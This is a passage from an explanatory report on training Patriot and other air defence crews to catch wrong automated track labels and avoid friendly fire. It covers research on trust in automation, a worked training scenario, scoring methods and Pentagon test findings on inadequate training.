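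The theory behind the training suggests that much of the benefit comes from variety, because trainees learn which details matter when the irrelevant ones change from one run to the next. If every mislabelled jet in a crew's scenarios is returning to the same airfield with a broken transponder, the crew may learn to recognise only that situation. If the jets also turn up elsewhere, at other heights and with working transponders set to the wrong code, the crew has to notice what they have in common, such as a speed that doesn't fit the label.

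During practice, pilots in the unpredictable group took longer to name the rudder failures, and three of them lost control at least once. A commander who compared the two groups' training scores would probably have picked the wrong programme.

### Failures of a new kind

Before the main test, the Dutch researchers gave the pilots a different surprise, which neither group had practised. As the aircraft lifted off, its speed indicator began to show a speed that was too low and falling. The unpredictable group was no better than the other group at finding the problem, and rated it just as surprising and hard to understand.

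The pilots had apparently learned something about engines, rudders and speed that they could apply in a new combination, but they had not become better at dealing with surprises in general. With only nine usable results in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a small general benefit, though it would very likely have shown one as large as the effect on the landings. The benefit of practice was even narrower in the spacecraft experiments, where practice with one function of an aid did not help with another function of the same aid.

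This agrees with Hawley and Mares's warning that rehearsing the 2003 accidents would not be enough. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022), a review funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration, also concludes that trainers cannot simply prepare pilots for each abnormal event, because automation is increasing the number that could occur. Hancock and colleagues want pilots to learn to adapt, but they considered a formal statistical summary of the research impossible. The case for teaching general adaptability therefore rests more on argument than on measured results.

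Teaching operators how the system works may also prepare them for failures that nobody has scripted. An operator who knows that the computer calls a track a missile when it dives steeply and does not answer IFF can predict that the computer will mistake some friendly jets for missiles, even without having seen this happen. *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions* (van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes a course built on this idea, in which 45 pilots of light aircraft diagnosed autopilot failures, some of them without being told anything in advance.

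Patriot soldiers seem to want something similar. Drzymala and colleagues asked them which single skill would most improve their supervision of the system. The most common answer was system knowledge, with 8 of the 31 replies. Critical or adaptive thinking came next among the thinking skills, with 7. These are opinions, and the soldiers had not tried different courses and compared them.

### How long the effect lasts

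Most of the experiments tested people within hours of their practice. The Dutch pilots took their surprise test in the same simulator session. Reichenbach and colleagues followed some of their students through four half-hour blocks. Those given a wrong diagnosis by the aid at the start were still checking more at the end, opening 97 per cent of the displays needed to confirm a diagnosis, against 92 per cent for the others. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the mistake and recovered slowly over the same period as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses.

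In the experiment with 45 people, which had the longest gap between practice and testing, the type of failure people had practised with still affected their errors a week later. But the differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the three-hour test, as everyone gained new experience of the same aid. A crew's wariness could fade similarly during months of watching correctly labelled airliners. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether it would, or how often a crew would need a reminder.

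Airport security partly addresses the problem of fading by mixing practice into the work. Threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The computer reveals that the threat was artificial if the screener presses the alarm button, and reports a miss if the screener passes the bag. Screeners therefore never go long without a target, and they find out at once whether they were right, which crews on deployment rarely do.

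An embedded trainer could in principle do the same on a live air defence console, since the US Army's definition allows training to overlay the equipment's normal operating mode. But a crew that mistakes a simulated missile for a real one may launch an interceptor into airspace with aircraft in it, a far more dangerous error than a screener stopping a suitcase over a false gun. A crew that has met many simulated attacks on its live screen might also take a real one for another test. Running such practice only with the launchers made safe would prevent a mistaken launch but would take the battery out of action while it lasted.

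Inserted weapons keep screeners from assuming that bags are harmless, and similar training would have been useful to the watch on Stark. A Patriot crew instead needs reminders that hostile labels can be wrong, so its version would have to insert friendly aircraft labelled as missiles and give credit for holding fire.

### What the training might cost

Extra checking could use up time a crew doesn't have, but the experiments are mildly reassuring. In Reichenbach and colleagues' session, students who had met an early failure checked more displays than the others, but the researchers found no sign that they took longer to accept or reject a diagnosis. However, both groups opened more than 90 per cent of the displays they needed, so there was little extra checking to slow anyone down. The Dutch pilots who trained unpredictably were slower to name some failures in practice but not reliably slower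 in the test.

Much less is known about the opposite error, rejecting correct advice. For a missile crew, that means holding fire against a real missile. The measures in the two Berlin papers include how often students followed wrong diagnoses but not how often they rejected correct ones. Without both, it is impossible to tell whether practice made people better at distinguishing good advice from bad or just more suspicious of all advice.

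A calculation with invented figures shows why the difference matters. Suppose a battery detects 9 missiles and 4 friendly jets, all labelled as missiles, and an untrained crew accepts every label. After course A, the crew accepts 95 per cent of the correct labels and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. If it takes course B instead, it accepts only 60 per cent of the correct labels and the same 20 per cent of the wrong ones.

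| | Real missiles engaged, of 9 | Friendly jets engaged, of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No course | 9 | 4 |
| Course A | 8.6 | 0.8 |
| Course B | 5.4 | 0.8 |

A test that used only mislabelled jets would give both courses the same score, although a commander would want course A and might well refuse course B. The Patriot crew that held its fire the day after Nathan White's death may have been more like a crew trained on course B, since it had simply stopped trusting the system.

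The narrowness of the training effect is somewhat reassuring. If students who experience missed alarms still trust the system's diagnoses, then teaching people to doubt one function need not destroy their trust in the others. An air defence crew might learn to doubt the label on a diving jet near an airfield and still fire promptly on a ballistic missile coming from the expected direction. Testing this would mean presenting crews with both in the same simulated battle.

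Flight instructors sometimes ask pilots to delay their recovery from an approaching stall so that they can feel how the aircraft behaves. Some experts object that this may teach pilots to ignore stall warnings. Similarly, an air defence crew rewarded for waiting while a mistaken missile label corrects itself may learn to disregard correct labels, so crews would also need scenarios in which the label stays the same because the missile is real.

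### From students to a crew with a minute

Students running a simulated spacecraft have no lives to protect, no officer waiting for an answer and no years of habit to overcome. The experiments with pilots help with the last difference, because the people who did badly in them were professionals with thousands of flying hours. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that experts are affected too, which makes it less likely that the results apply only to students, but also less likely that experience alone will protect a crew.

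A bigger obstacle to applying this result to air defence is that participants in the spacecraft task could always find conclusive evidence against a wrong diagnosis within a few clicks. The crew that shot down the Tornado was largely cut off from other sources, so being more willing to check would have helped only a little. The crew that shot down the F/A-18 had useful data one page away but no time to read it.

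In those conditions, it may be better to practise the check until it is fast than to teach crews to be generally doubtful. A crew could learn to compare speed, height and likely launch point within a few seconds for every track labelled as a missile, much as pilots memorise the first steps of an emergency procedure. The experiments do not show whether people can do this under fire and still notice what the numbers mean, which the students failed to do even when they looked.

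The trainees in the spacecraft task each worked alone with one aid, whereas air defence crews work in teams. A second person might catch what the first one missed, but on Vincennes the crew accepted a colleague's mistaken reports, and in the F/A-18 case several units supported the same error. Practice for crews would therefore have to include wrong information from other people.

Trainees may also come to expect surprises. Every student in the Berlin experiments had heard that the aid could fail, and the Dutch pilots in the unpredictable group knew before each new failure that something would go wrong. A crew that has learned to look for planted problems in the simulator might watch less closely on a quiet night at a real site, where nobody plants them. Exercises in which nothing goes wrong would offer some protection, because the crew could no longer assume that every session contains a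 problem.

In 2006, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco listed training for unreliable automation among six unresolved problems hindering better air defence training, in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*. They also doubted that the Army gave soldiers enough time in their jobs to develop adaptive expertise, which they thought had to rest on a solid grasp of routine operations. The Berlin students spent hours learning to find faults by hand before they used the aid. An operator who has never learned to judge a track without the label may notice that something is wrong but still be unable to identify the track correctly.

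## How is a scenario with ambiguous tracks and faults built?

After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy ran a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which produced a method for writing training scenarios. The writer first chooses a decision that trainees need to practise, then scripts events that require them to make it. The psychologist Janis Cannon-Bowers and colleagues described the method in 1998, and Hawley and Mares adapted it for Patriot.

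A scenario writer who starts with a large air battle instead cannot be sure that the right decisions will come up. In the Patriot certification exercises that Graves and colleagues watched, crews constantly had to prioritise tasks but faced other real decisions only once or twice a day, or in about every other battle.

Hawley and Mares report that the Navy concluded, after more than ten years of research, that better displays cannot make up for weak skills and that ships must train teams as well as individuals. A scenario about a wrong label should therefore involve the whole crew, including the person on the radio, who may be the only one to hear that the label is wrong.

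### From a decision to a script

The cycle that Hawley and Mares recommend has six steps:

1. Analyse the job and list the skills it requires.
2. Turn those skills into learning objectives.
3. Script events that call for each skill.
4. Decide what evaluators will look for and what counts as good enough.
5. Run the scenario and work out why the crew did anything badly.
6. Debrief the crew and let them practise the weak parts again.

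An omission in the first step carries through to all the others. Hawley and Mares examined the programme of a Patriot battalion whose task list shows how this can happen. From Table IV upwards, its air battle tasks are to conduct operations against "hostile aircraft" and ballistic missiles. Crews also have to process the orders that show where friendly aircraft will fly, but no task title mentions recognising a friendly aircraft, a wrong label or a false track. The manuals behind the titles may cover these, but a scenario writer working from the list alone would have no reason to include them. Hawley and colleagues cite the Defense Science Board's complaint that the Army rarely does this analysis properly, and warn against merely updating an old task list when a system takes on a new mission.

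In the fourth step, a performance measure describes something an evaluator can definitely see or hear, such as an operator reading out a track's speed. A standard sets how well or how quickly the operator must do it. Hawley and colleagues point out that a trainee could meet the standard for every task and still not know how to fight an air battle, so crews also need standards for the whole job.

Crews can also reach the same result in an air battle through different actions, so evaluators need a list of acceptable actions for each event rather than one correct sequence of switches.

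### A jet with no transponder and a missile that isn't there

In this invented scenario, a battery defends an airfield in semi-automatic mode, so the crew must approve every launch. The crew can reach battalion headquarters and a neighbouring battery by radio, and the neighbour's radar covers the same airspace. The crew may fire at a missile on its own authority but needs the battalion's permission to fire at an aircraft.

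The main decision to practise is whether to fire at a track labelled as a missile when other evidence contradicts the label. Crews should learn to compare the label with the track's speed and path, and to ask another unit when there is time. They should also learn to fire promptly when the evidence supports the label.

| Time (min:sec) | Event | Cues | Acceptable actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Four friendly jets return through their corridor | Correct IFF replies and labels | Monitor them |
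| 2:00 | The neighbouring battery mentions that a fifth jet has an electrical fault | Its transponder may be dead | Tell the whole crew |
| 4:00 | The fifth jet appears 60 km away, outside the corridor; label "aircraft, unknown" | 200 metres per second; no IFF reply | Challenge it again; ask the battalion about it |
| 6:00 | The jet, now 36 km away, starts to descend; label changes to "anti-radiation missile, hostile" | Speed unchanged; no second track has separated from it | Read out its speed and height; prepare a launcher but hold fire |
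| 6:20 | A false track appears; label "ballistic missile, hostile"; predicted impact on the airfield at 7:50 | Launch point in friendly territory; nothing on the neighbour's radar | Ask the neighbour while someone else watches the jet; hold fire if the neighbour sees nothing |
| 7:00 | The jet turns towards the runway; label returns to "aircraft, unknown" | Its path now fits a landing | Report the wrong label |
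| 7:50 | The false track disappears | No impact | Report it and save its data |
| 10:00 | A real ballistic missile appears, correctly labelled; predicted impact at 11:30 | Launch point in enemy territory; the neighbour sees it too | Fire by 11:00 |

At 200 metres per second, the jet is much slower than most anti-radiation missiles, which is the best evidence against its label. If the jet had launched a missile, the radar should also have shown a second track moving away from it. The crew has to notice this before the false track distracts it 20 seconds later.

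The false track is harder to judge. If the neighbour does not answer by 7:20, the crew has run out of time to check, and firing is acceptable as long as the interceptor stays clear of the jet. This would waste a missile, but evaluators should not mark it as an error just because they know the track is false. But a crew that fires without asking anyone has made the mistake the scenario is meant to expose.

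The script also has to cover what happens if the crew makes the wrong choice. If the crew fires at the jet, the track disappears and the battalion later reports an aircraft missing. Whoever plays the neighbouring battery needs to know what its radar shows, because an improvised answer could remove the contradiction or reveal it.

Evaluators can't judge the crew by the result alone, because a crew that forgot about the jet while dealing with the false missile would leave it unharmed, just like a crew that worked out what the jet was. For the event at 6:00, evaluators could usefully check whether an operator reads out the speed and says what it means for the label. The standard might be to do this within 15 seconds, though the designers would need to test that with experienced crews first.

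The debrief could include these questions:

- Who heard about the electrical fault, and whom did they tell?
- What did you think the track was just before its label changed, and what would have changed your mind?
- How fast was it flying, and how fast would you expect a missile to fly?
- What did you conclude from the missing IFF reply?
- Would the neighbour's radar have seen a real missile at that position?
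- Did the false missile make you slower to fire at the real one?

Hawley and Mares want the debrief to explain why an action was right or wrong, because a replay of events does not correct a trainee's understanding of how the system works. They recommend giving this feedback immediately and then letting the trainee practise again. Hawley and colleagues warn that without an experienced instructor watching closely, a simulated battle is "free play" from which trainees learn little. They had seen a lot of free play in air defence units.

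### When trainees know the script

Crews that repeat a scenario soon recognise it. Hawley and Mares judge that a scenario can be used about three times, but they do not report an experiment that measured this limit. If it is about right, a crew that needs to practise a decision 12 times needs at least four scenarios.

Recognising a scenario also makes a crew's score unreliable. A crew on its fourth run may hold fire because it remembers the jet, and its improved score would not predict what it would do with an unfamiliar track. Graves and colleagues saw trainers respond to poor performance by running the same battle or a close variation again. Crews tended to repeat their earlier steps instead of working out a new solution.

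A variation that keeps the opening but changes what is true works better than one that changes only the names and map positions. In one version of the example, the electrical fault belongs to a jet that has already landed, and the track at 4:00 is an enemy aircraft that really does launch an anti-radiation missile. In another, the first ballistic missile is real and the neighbour's radar is out of action. Crews who remember the original version would get the wrong answer unless they checked again.

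The example is also very close to the Tornado shootdown, and on its own it would be the kind of replay that Hawley and Mares consider insufficient. A scenario writer can cover the wider class of errors by defining it as cases where one source of information is wrong and another source could show the mistake. The wrong source might be an old IFF reply that stays on the screen, an out-of-date flight plan or a colleague who reads out the wrong number. Two jets might share one track, or one jet might appear twice because two radars disagree about its position.

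This definition would still leave out errors that no available evidence contradicts. Crews need some practice with these errors too, since in real operations they may have to decide before they can identify a track.

### Easy scenarios first

Hawley and Mares would save the example for the second stage of their scheme, in which scenarios become steadily more varied and unfamiliar, because beginners need routine expertise first. Crews who stop after the first stage often fail to notice that a situation has changed and their drill no longer fits.

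The order makes sense because a crew that is still learning the switches has little attention left to notice a contradiction between a track's speed and its label. But it also means that crews first learn the system with labels that are always right. They may even deploy with only that experience, because Graves and colleagues describe Table VIII as the certificate needed for a real mission, and in Hawley and Mares's scheme a Table VIII crew is still a novice crew. One solution would be to include a few simple wrong labels near the end of the first stage. In the Berlin spacecraft experiments, even one early mistake by the aid seemed to make people less likely to follow a later mistake.

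Time is another difficulty. The battalion that Hawley and Mares examined expected soldiers to complete basic certification within 90 days of arrival, Table VIII within 180 and the advanced level within 270. Full certification as a tactical control officer in Israel's Patriot force took at least 31 months, including time in a unit, and American air traffic controllers for long-distance flights needed 28 to 40 months. Hawley and Mares cite a rule of thumb that entry-level expertise in any complex activity takes 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. Hawley and colleagues mention another estimate of 10,000 hours. Neither figure was measured on missile crews, but judging by both, much of the second stage would probably have to come after the last certificate. Reading and tactical seminars were a major part of the battalion's training at that point.

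More exercises might not solve this. When Hawley and Mares watched a unit train on new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006, soldiers completed the training events without meeting the performance objectives.

Hawley and Mares also think that adaptive expertise develops best in crews that stay together, which is difficult in units where people often change jobs. They suggest training crews as airlines do, to share information, divide the work and challenge one another. Research in Army aviation found that this training worked about as well as keeping crews together. A crew with this training might handle the two simultaneous tracks in the example better, though that is an inference from helicopter crews.

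### The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer

Graves and colleagues tried a smaller solution, a desktop program called the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer. Before designing it, they interviewed 25 trainers and leaders at the air defence school and 30 more from operational units and their headquarters. They concluded that Patriot training focused on remembering and carrying out procedures. Experts told them that decision-making would improve with experience but could not say which experiences mattered. The experts also rarely agreed on every aspect of how to think through a battle.

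The researchers then asked 26 specialists for situations that require a decision. Of the nine they identified, three involve tracks with a doubtful identity or type, two concern equipment faults and reloading, and four concern cruise missiles or large, complicated attacks. Even a trainer designed around difficult decisions therefore included several situations with recognisable attackers.

The program has five modules of increasing difficulty. In the first, soldiers make three decisions and hear an expert's reasoning after each. The second lets them reconsider if they score badly. In the last three, they make several decisions before receiving feedback. Poor choices in these modules lead to disastrous consequences, after which soldiers can choose again. Throughout, the program sorts information under mission, enemy, terrain, troops and time, a checklist that soldiers already know from Army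 planning.

Four Patriot specialists agreed on the answers used for scoring. Where soldiers rank their choices, the program subtracts the experts' rank for each option from the soldier's, squares the difference and adds up the results:

score = Σ (soldier's rank − experts' rank)²

A score of zero means that a soldier's answers agree completely with the experts'. In an example where the worst possible score is 26, three soldiers score 2, 8 and 24, or 8, 31 and 92 per cent of the maximum. The program therefore rates their answers as similar, related and dissimilar to the experts', respectively.

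This gives useful feedback when there is no single correct answer, but it measures agreement with four experts. Some soldiers disputed the experts' reasoning, and one pointed out that their battery had different procedures. A scenario writer can know that a track is a friendly jet, but the best action at a particular second may still be a matter of opinion, so identifying the track and choosing an action should be scored separately.

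The trial took place at Fort Bragg in North Carolina with 20 soldiers: 16 operators and four warrant officers. None was a commissioned officer, although lieutenants usually lead the crews. The soldiers spent an average of two hours and 13 minutes on the program. Average scores fell from 76 per cent in the first module to 64 in the second, then to 53, 42 and 48 in the three advanced ones. The last figure may be too high, because it assumes a maximum of 15 points while the module's three problems add up to 19. With a maximum of 19, the score would be 39 per cent. The decline shows that the modules became harder, but it does not show whether the soldiers were learning.

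To measure learning, Graves and colleagues gave soldiers a single form after the training and asked them to rate their skills both before and after it. The ratings showed statistically significant improvement in six of 11 areas, such as setting priorities and anticipating what hostile aircraft would do. The average rating for dealing with wrongly classified tracks rose from 3.7 to 4.3 on a scale of 0 to 7, just short of statistical significance. The soldiers may also have expected to see an improvement because they had just spent two hours on a course.

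The trial had no comparison group and did not test the soldiers later in a simulator or on a real console. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether the program improves decisions in operations. The trial does show that designers can build unclassified exercises that soldiers find challenging and mostly realistic. In the questionnaire before training, 14 of the 20 soldiers said that they often or always received training in dealing with wrong classifications. This unit may have had better training than the units the researchers had watched, or its soldiers may have overstated how often they received it.

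### How often should rare events appear?

A crew that fights 100 simulated battles a year, with 20 friendly aircraft in each, sees 2,000 friendly tracks. If the real system mislabelled one in 10,000, as in the earlier invented example, the crew would see one wrong label every five years in an exact simulation. To give the crew ten wrong labels a year to practise on, the scenario writer would have to make the error 50 times as common as in the real system.

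This could make the system look much less reliable than it is, but the effect depends on how many real missiles the scenarios contain. If the year's battles include 10 mislabelled jets and 10 real missiles, half of all missile labels are right. With 500 real missiles, about 98 per cent are right. With 22, the share is about 69 per cent, close to the figure calculated earlier for the 2003 totals. A writer can therefore make mislabelled jets more common and keep the label's reliability realistic by adding real missiles in proportion.

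A scenario writer needs to know the system's real error rates and the likely mix of aircraft and missiles in the next war. Classified tests may provide the error rates, if the results reach scenario writers. The mix is a guess, so crews need practice with several.

Even with the right proportions, such training would give crews a false impression of how often anything happens. A crew might see a missile label every few minutes in training and then none for months on deployment. Runs at realistic frequencies could correct this. Most would be long watches with ordinary air traffic in which nothing goes wrong. These runs would take up expensive crew time and give little practice in making decisions, so they would have to supplement the busier scenarios rather than replace them.

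The earlier vigilance and visual search experiments give some indirect support for including quiet periods and varying the mix between sessions, but they did not involve crews checking an automated label.

Instructors could also tell crews that the scenarios are exaggerated. In the earlier experiments on briefings, a general warning did not correct false expectations. Exact figures reduced false alarms but led to more missed targets. Crews should probably hear the estimated real rate and then experience it in a few runs, but this combination is a proposal based on separate findings.

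A warning would at least address one of Hawley and Mares's concerns. They write that surprises in training are not a complete remedy if trainees come to see the few they have met as representative of everything they will face.

### Measuring hesitation

Heavy practice with wrong labels may also make a crew slow to fire at a real missile. Graves and colleagues argue that letting through a weapon of mass destruction would be a much greater disaster than losing a friendly aircrew, terrible as that is. They add that no American crew has let such an attack through in recent combat, so scenario writers have had real friendly-fire cases to copy but no recent American cases of fatal hesitation.

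In one problem in their trainer, ten ballistic missiles approach in two groups while the system's IFF is not working properly. Of 17 soldiers, 13 chose to engage the first seven missiles, but three chose to wait for IFF to confirm that the tracks were hostile. Air defence units engage ballistic missiles according to their classification, so the soldiers did not need that confirmation. The ambiguous tracks in the earlier modules may have encouraged the three to wait, or the three may have already misunderstood the rule. The trial can't separate these explanations because it had no group that skipped those modules.

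As the comparison of courses A and B showed, a fair test has to count both missed missiles and shots at friendly jets. Evaluators can calculate the crew's sensitivity as z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of real missiles the crew fires at, F is the share of friendly jets it fires at, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The invented figures below show an example.

| | Real missiles fired at | Friendly jets fired at | Sensitivity |
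|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 50% | 1.28 |
| After course 1 | 60% | 16% | 1.25 |
| After course 2 | 90% | 16% | 2.28 |

Course 1 has only made the crew more reluctant to fire, while Course 2 has taught it to tell which tracks are real missiles. Timing also matters, because a crew that fires at every real missile but too late still fails to defend the airfield.

The worked scenario contains both a friendly jet and a real missile, so each run tests the crew once on each. Ten runs would be about the minimum for a single crew. If training had no effect and the crew still fired at half of all friendly jets, it would fire at two or fewer out of ten about one time in 18 by luck. If no scenario can be used more than three times, ten runs require at least four versions, none of which the crew may have seen during the course. A battalion could get a more reliable answer by combining results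 from several crews.

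## Do today's trainers present ambiguous tracks, friendly aircraft and faults?

Patriot's simulators could show ambiguous tracks before the shootdowns of 2003. In the 1990s, Adelman and colleagues tested 28 two-person crews on one programmed with aircraft whose cues conflicted, some suggesting a friend and others an enemy. Brooks, Ciavarelli and colleagues (2012) report in *Analysis of System Training Impact for Major Defense Acquisition Programs (MDAPs)* that crews who had worked together longer did better, but only on tasks they routinely trained for. Their experience did not help them handle conflicting cues, a task Brooks and colleagues describe as infrequent.

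It is therefore hard to tell from a simulator's features what its users practise. The best-documented case is Patriot between 2006 and 2017, when operational tests repeatedly showed problems with training. Later evidence comes mostly from a course plan, an official's speech and accounts of incidents.

### Friendly fire in the 2006 test

After the invasion of Iraq, the Army rewrote Patriot's software, partly to correct the faults behind the shootdowns. It tested the new version, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), from the summer of 2006 to early 2007. Hawley, whose team evaluated the soldiers' performance, wrote that attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent". Tracks dropped out, the system matched them incorrectly and units lost their network connections. The attacks were presumably simulated, and Hawley did not say how many there were.

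The test could not show how much of this was due to the software and how much to training. Hawley had warned beforehand that the unit's preparation neglected air battles, its main task in the test, and gave soldiers too little feedback. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E (Director, Operational Test and Evaluation), found in its fiscal year 2007 report, *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, that PDB-6 gave some operators more work. It also found that some operations required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

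Before 2003, the Army assumed that operators would compensate for the software's known classification errors, but according to Hawley it never tested whether they could. The PDB-6 test was a chance to find out, but the testers treated operator performance as a secondary issue that questionnaires could mostly cover. An operator who doesn't know that the software confuses jets with missiles is unlikely to mention it in a questionnaire. Hawley also reported that the Army's request to release PDB-6 mostly ignored the human performance problems.

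### Five reports that training was inadequate

The Army tested a later version, PDB-7, between May 2012 and January 2013. DOT&E wrote in its fiscal 2013 report that Patriot training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements", and that this had also been true in the tests of PDB-6 and PDB-6.5.

DOT&E repeated the sentence almost word for word in each of the next four years. Its *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)* for fiscal 2014 and its reports for fiscal 2015 and 2016 restated the finding without a new operational test. The fiscal 2017 report added the operational test of PDB-8. The five reports are therefore based on four tests over about 11 years.

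The finding was consistent across four versions of the software, but it describes how well prepared the operators were, not what they had practised. The public reports do not define a "complex" engagement. It could involve a dozen unmistakable missiles arriving together, or one mislabelled jet. A crew trained only on clean scenarios might fail in either case, but so might a crew that had seen many ambiguous tracks and had too little practice with the controls.

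Staff turnover, which better scenarios would not have prevented, also affected the results. Before the PDB-7 test, the Army moved many of the test unit's experienced operators to units about to deploy. DOT&E found that this made the problem worse and left the unit with many inexperienced users.

In 2014, DOT&E reported that no money was available to fix the training and that management had accepted the risk to the results of the next operational test. Three years later, DOT&E's recommendation to improve training was still open.

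In the 2017 PDB-8 test, Patriot hit all five of its targets, four ballistic missiles and a cruise missile, but the report that recorded those hits also rated the training inadequate. Shooting down real missiles is a demanding test of the equipment, but a range that presents only targets cannot show whether a crew would hold fire on a friendly aircraft.

DOT&E's recommendations are more informative about the conditions crews had faced in tests. In fiscal 2005, it asked the Army to test Patriot during joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft types. That recommendation was still open in fiscal 2017. DOT&E also wanted test targets launched unannounced within longer periods, which suggests crews had known roughly when to expect them.

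DOT&E's third recommendation was a flight test against an anti-radiation missile to check the Army's models and simulations. Patriot had misclassified the Tornado as one of these missiles. The Army had scheduled such a test for December 2007, but DOT&E was still asking for one ten years later. By 2016 the Army had postponed the PDB-8 version of the test to 2021 because it had no suitable target. If Patriot's trainers use the same models, crews may have been learning to tell jets from a simulated missile that nobody had properly checked against a real one.

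All these recommendations were about tests, and crews may have had more varied practice elsewhere. DOT&E's *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)* for fiscal 2019 does not include the sentence about inadequate training, but that report covers only a cybersecurity assessment, so the omission is no evidence that training had improved.

### What Patriot's simulators can present

Brooks and colleagues describe the training devices in 2012. The embedded Troop Proficiency Trainer came with the original Patriot system. Users can write their own scenarios for it, but it can't pause, replay or fast-forward them and gives no automatic feedback. These limits make it harder to stop when a track's label changes and ask the crew what they think it is.

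Brooks and colleagues cite a 1988 review of embedded training across the armed services, which found that Patriot had so few ready-made scenarios that trainees "learn the scenarios", including where and when targets would appear. The ability to write new scenarios is of little use if instructors lack the time or knowledge to write them.

The training software has had faults of its own. In a 1982 test, crews complained that it signalled the wrong targets and left alert messages on the screen. More than 30 years later, DOT&E found that the PDB-8 training software sometimes gave spurious alerts and displayed some scripted targets incorrectly. Such faults give crews poor practice for real ones, because they come from the trainer and may never occur in operations. They could teach a crew to dismiss a strange alert as a simulator problem.

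A separate device, the Reconfigurable Tactical Operations Simulator, lets instructors script timed events and can represent other air defence systems. Brooks and colleagues call it a part-task trainer because it supports many, but not all, air battle tasks. A tabletop version of the operators' consoles replaced the older classroom simulator at the Army's air defence school.

The mobile flight mission simulator is better suited to producing realistic errors, because it presents simulated targets to real Patriot equipment. By 2007 the Army had acquired a second one to test two batteries together against realistic numbers of simulated targets and live friendly and enemy aircraft. The Army also planned to use the simulators for training.

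At that time, DOT&E was still asking the Army to make these simulators model IFF and jamming. Without IFF, the simulators could not properly reproduce the missing reply that contributed to the loss of the Tornado. The request is no longer among the open recommendations in the fiscal 2013 report, which suggests that the Army had dealt with it.

| Device | What it can present | What is known about its use |
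|---|---|---|
| Troop Proficiency Trainer | Scenarios written by its users; published descriptions do not specify whether they can include wrong labels | By 1988, trainees had learned the few ready-made scenarios |
| Reconfigurable Tactical Operations Simulator | Timed events; many air battle tasks | Major exercises, experiments and training since 2007; Brooks and colleagues do not describe the tracks |
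| Mobile flight mission simulator | Simulated targets, with live aircraft alongside | Operational tests; the Army planned training use in 2007 |

### An exercise against friendly fire

The master's thesis *Evaluating Simulated Military Training Exercises* (Boese, 2013) gives an unusually detailed description of one training scenario, the final exercise of a three-week course for fire control officers. These Army officers work inside an Air Force, Navy or Marine Corps control unit and authorise Patriot battalions to fire, and part of their job is to prevent friendly fire. The Army created the course in response to the Defense Science Board's criticisms after 2003.

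For the exercise, each student joined an Air Force crew in a simulated control centre at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico. Friendly and enemy fighters flew near a border from the start, and enemy missiles appeared at programmed times. People controlled the friendly aircraft, while the enemy ones followed fixed routes. The student had to direct two Patriot battalions over almost constant radio traffic and check with the Air Force crew that the battalions were not about to fire at a friendly aircraft.

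A full run included three tracks that Boese calls "questionable" because they were hard to classify and could have been friendly aircraft. All three were enemy missiles, so although the run also contained friendly aircraft, the right response to every questionable track was to fire.

The scoring rewarded firing too. Students passed if they ordered successful defences against all incoming missiles, and Boese measured their skill by how quickly they gave the order to engage. He argued that faster officers would also be better at preventing friendly fire, because they would have more time to investigate other unknown tracks before Patriot crews had to defend themselves. That is plausible when there are several tracks, but an officer who correctly refused to engage a mislabelled jet would have no response time to record.

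Students were also graded on the same scenario they had practised about two days earlier. In August 2012, all but one student let at least one missile through in the practice runs, and about 47 per cent of the questionable missiles hit their targets. In the graded runs, students engaged the first of these missiles just over three minutes sooner on average. They may have become better at directing an air battle, but they had also learned when the missiles would arrive and that the questionable tracks were hostile.

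In January 2012, all 13 students passed the graded run. Some started late or finished early, so they did not face all three questionable missiles, and one faced none. The Army still gave them the same certificate as the others.

Adding a friendly jet mislabelled as a missile would probably not have required expensive new equipment. People were already flying the friendly aircraft, and Boese put the contractor support for an exercise at about $40,000. One person at an emulator represented each Patriot battalion and could have reported the wrong label by radio.

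Boese described a simplified version of the scenario to avoid revealing classified details, and the Army may have changed it since 2012. The students were also senior to the crews who operate Patriot's consoles. His account is still evidence that an exercise can include friendly aircraft, and have protecting them as one of its aims, without testing whether trainees hold fire when a track looks hostile.

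There is less detail on the larger joint tests. In October 2012, an Aegis ship, a Patriot unit and a THAAD battery, which defends against ballistic missiles at higher altitudes, took part in a flight test in the Pacific. DOT&E lists ballistic missiles and air-breathing targets for the test but does not mention friendly aircraft. USS Gettysburg's later downing of a friendly jet exposed a lack of joint practice among Aegis crews, though the published findings do not describe the training scenarios.

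### What has changed since 2017

A formal course now teaches some of what crews did not know in 2003. The Fires Center of Excellence's *Patriot Top Gun Individual Student Assessment Plan (ISAP)* (2022) sets out a six-week course for Army officers at Fort Sill, Oklahoma. One module covers the software's limitations, IFF and how Patriot classifies a track as an anti-radiation missile.

Students need 90 per cent to pass the module, but its exam consists of multiple-choice and true/false questions. At the end of the course, each student presents and defends a plan for positioning air defences, prepared with training software. The course plan does not list a simulated air battle among the graded assessments. Students also do practical exercises, which may include ambiguous tracks, but passing the course does not in itself show that an officer has caught a wrong label under pressure.

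The course is for officers, not every console operator. Its graduates could pass on what they learn to scenario writers and crews. That would address the failure Hawley described, in which test results did not reach the people who needed them. The assessment plan does not establish whether graduates pass on what they learn.

The Army's basic list of tasks also covers friendly aircraft to some extent. Brooks and colleagues describe an early version of the air battle task in which one of the ten main steps was to ensure that there were no friendly casualties. The Army later split the task into several, including one called "Perform Friendly Protect". But a crew could practise that task using only correctly labelled friendly aircraft.

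Supervised time in the control station could also give operators experience of ordinary traffic. Brooks and colleagues, using information from 2006, report that Israeli Patriot operators spent up to a year there under supervision before they could qualify, while American operators could start working at a console immediately after initial training. Germany and Denmark also required more preparation than the United States. However, a year of ordinary watches would probably include few tracks wrongly labelled as missiles.

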